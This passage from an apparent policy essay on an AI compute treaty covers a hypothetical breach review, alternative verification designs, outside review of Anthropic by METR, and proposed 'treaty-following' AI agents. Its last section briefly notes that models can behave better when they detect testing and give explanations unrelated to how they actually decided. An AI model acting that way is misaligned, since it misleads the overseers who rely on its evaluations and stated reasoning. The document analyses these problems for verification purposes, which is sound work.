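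**If B refuses.** B might ignore the query, withhold its data or turn the experts away. Refusing would not prove that B had trained a model in secret, since it might be protecting an unrelated military project. But it would breach Article 4 unless B offered another way to answer, such as letting the experts count the chips while screens hid everything else. If B missed the 8 March deadline, the case would go straight to the expert visit. If B refused the visit too, the other parties could find a breach of Article 4 on 30 March without deciding what had happened inside the building, and A would not have to disclose its intelligence to win the vote.

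The consequences would escalate. For a missed deadline, the other parties would publish a notice and suspend B's vote at the Review Meeting. For a refused visit or a deliberate unlicensed run, they would stop exporting AI chips to B and stop sharing test results with it. If B still hadn't complied after 30 days, they could suspend their own duties towards it. They should be reluctant to do this, because they would then be hiding their training runs from the state they trust least. B could also withdraw, so the notice period for withdrawal would have to be longer than the review. Six months would be enough, and is within the range of the existing drafts.

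Even this timetable may be too slow. At a realistic 40% of top speed, B's 12,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about 24 days, so a run that began on 1 January would have finished five weeks before A sent its query. A site ten times as large could do it in under three days. The review has a better chance of interrupting much larger runs. For smaller ones, it would mainly serve to warn the other parties and press B to test the model before using it. As in the repeated game described earlier, even certain detection would not deter a state that expected a secret run to give it a permanent lead.

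### Changing the design

Negotiators could change most parts of this procedure separately. The table compares the illustration with one alternative for each choice.

| Choice | In the illustration | Alternative | Gain from the alternative | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who verifies | Neutral experts from an approved list | Inspectors from the accusing state | The accuser trusts the results | The accused fears spying |
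| Who judges | The parties not involved in the case | An independent panel whose findings bind | Alliances matter less | The panel would be close to a court, which some states will refuse |
| Voting rule | Seven of ten | Consensus | The whole group stands behind a finding | One ally of the accused can block it |
| Publicity | Private until the finding | Open from the first query | Public pressure starts early | More secrets leak, and it's harder to back down |
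| Consequences | Agreed in advance, in steps | Decided case by case | The response can fit the circumstances | States bargain during a crisis, and the threat is less credible |
| Courts | None | A court for procedural duties only | A neutral ruling on a missed deadline | It may cost the agreement some members |

Anthropic has tried some of the options for verification and publicity. It gave researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, internal data and interviews with its staff. In November 2026 they reported that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing the details would have helped rivals speed up too. Anthropic's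 *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as Anthropic's own risk teams have.

So a leading developer can admit outside reviewers without making its most valuable secrets public. But Anthropic chose its reviewers and decided what to redact. A treaty should take both decisions away from the state under review. The approved list does this for the choice of experts. For redactions, one of the three experts could read the full text and confirm that the redacted passages don't affect the finding.

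The voting rule depends on having enough parties. Requiring seven votes out of ten prevents a single ally from protecting the accused, but four allies could still do it. If only the United States and China signed an agreement, no uninvolved parties could vote. The experts' report would be the last neutral step, and each government would draw its own conclusion from it. This is a strong reason to include other countries, even those without frontier developers.

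Letting a court rule on procedural duties would have two advantages. A judge could settle whether B answered by 8 March by checking the dates on two letters, without seeing any secrets, and a ruling would give A firmer legal ground for countermeasures. But the case would probably take much longer than the review, and B could complicate it by claiming that it had offered another way to answer. Governments that distrust international courts may also doubt that judges would rule only on procedure. It would be reasonable to put the court in an optional protocol, so that it doesn't delay the main agreement.

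### AI agents that follow the treaty

Governments increasingly use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and an agent could break a treaty without anyone ordering it to. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy agents that obey instructions unless this would violate a particular treaty. Before acting, such an agent would look for treaty provisions that might apply, interpret them and estimate the risk of a breach. If the risk was too high, it would refuse and could suggest another plan.

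Under the illustrative agreement, an agent that manages a government data centre could refuse to start a large training job until it found a valid licence. An agent that monitors security could draft an incident notice well before the 72-hour deadline. If other states could confirm that these agents were in use, they might need fewer human inspections.

AI systems have become fairly good at this kind of legal work. In one experiment, researchers anonymously submitted AI-written arguments to the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading contest in international law, and the judges gave them average to superior scores. But the judges found the legal analysis weaker than the writing. AI models can also still invent sources or change their answers when a question is slightly reworded, and their answers may be biased toward the interests of the company or government that built them.

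A model's explanation of its decision may be unreliable too. The law professors Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked AI models about customary international law. The models correctly described how a lawyer should identify a customary rule, but further questioning showed that they hadn't used that method for their own answers. A reviewer might therefore approve an agent's written reasoning even though it had little to do with the agent's decision. Models can also behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

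*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that an arbitral body attached to the treaty could settle doubtful points for the agents. This agreement also lacks a court, so the Review Meeting would have to settle them by issuing agreed interpretations under Article 5. Until it did, agents from rival countries might interpret the same clause differently.

The hardest problem is proving that a state uses the agents it has shown to the reviewers. A government could publish an agent's instructions and then run a different version. Checking for this requires access to data centres, and the need for that access also makes the rest of the agreement difficult to verify. Even an agent that always followed the treaty would not stop officials who wanted to cheat, because they could give the work to people or to an ordinary AI system. Treaty-following agents would be most useful for preventing accidental breaches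 by a government that already intends to comply.
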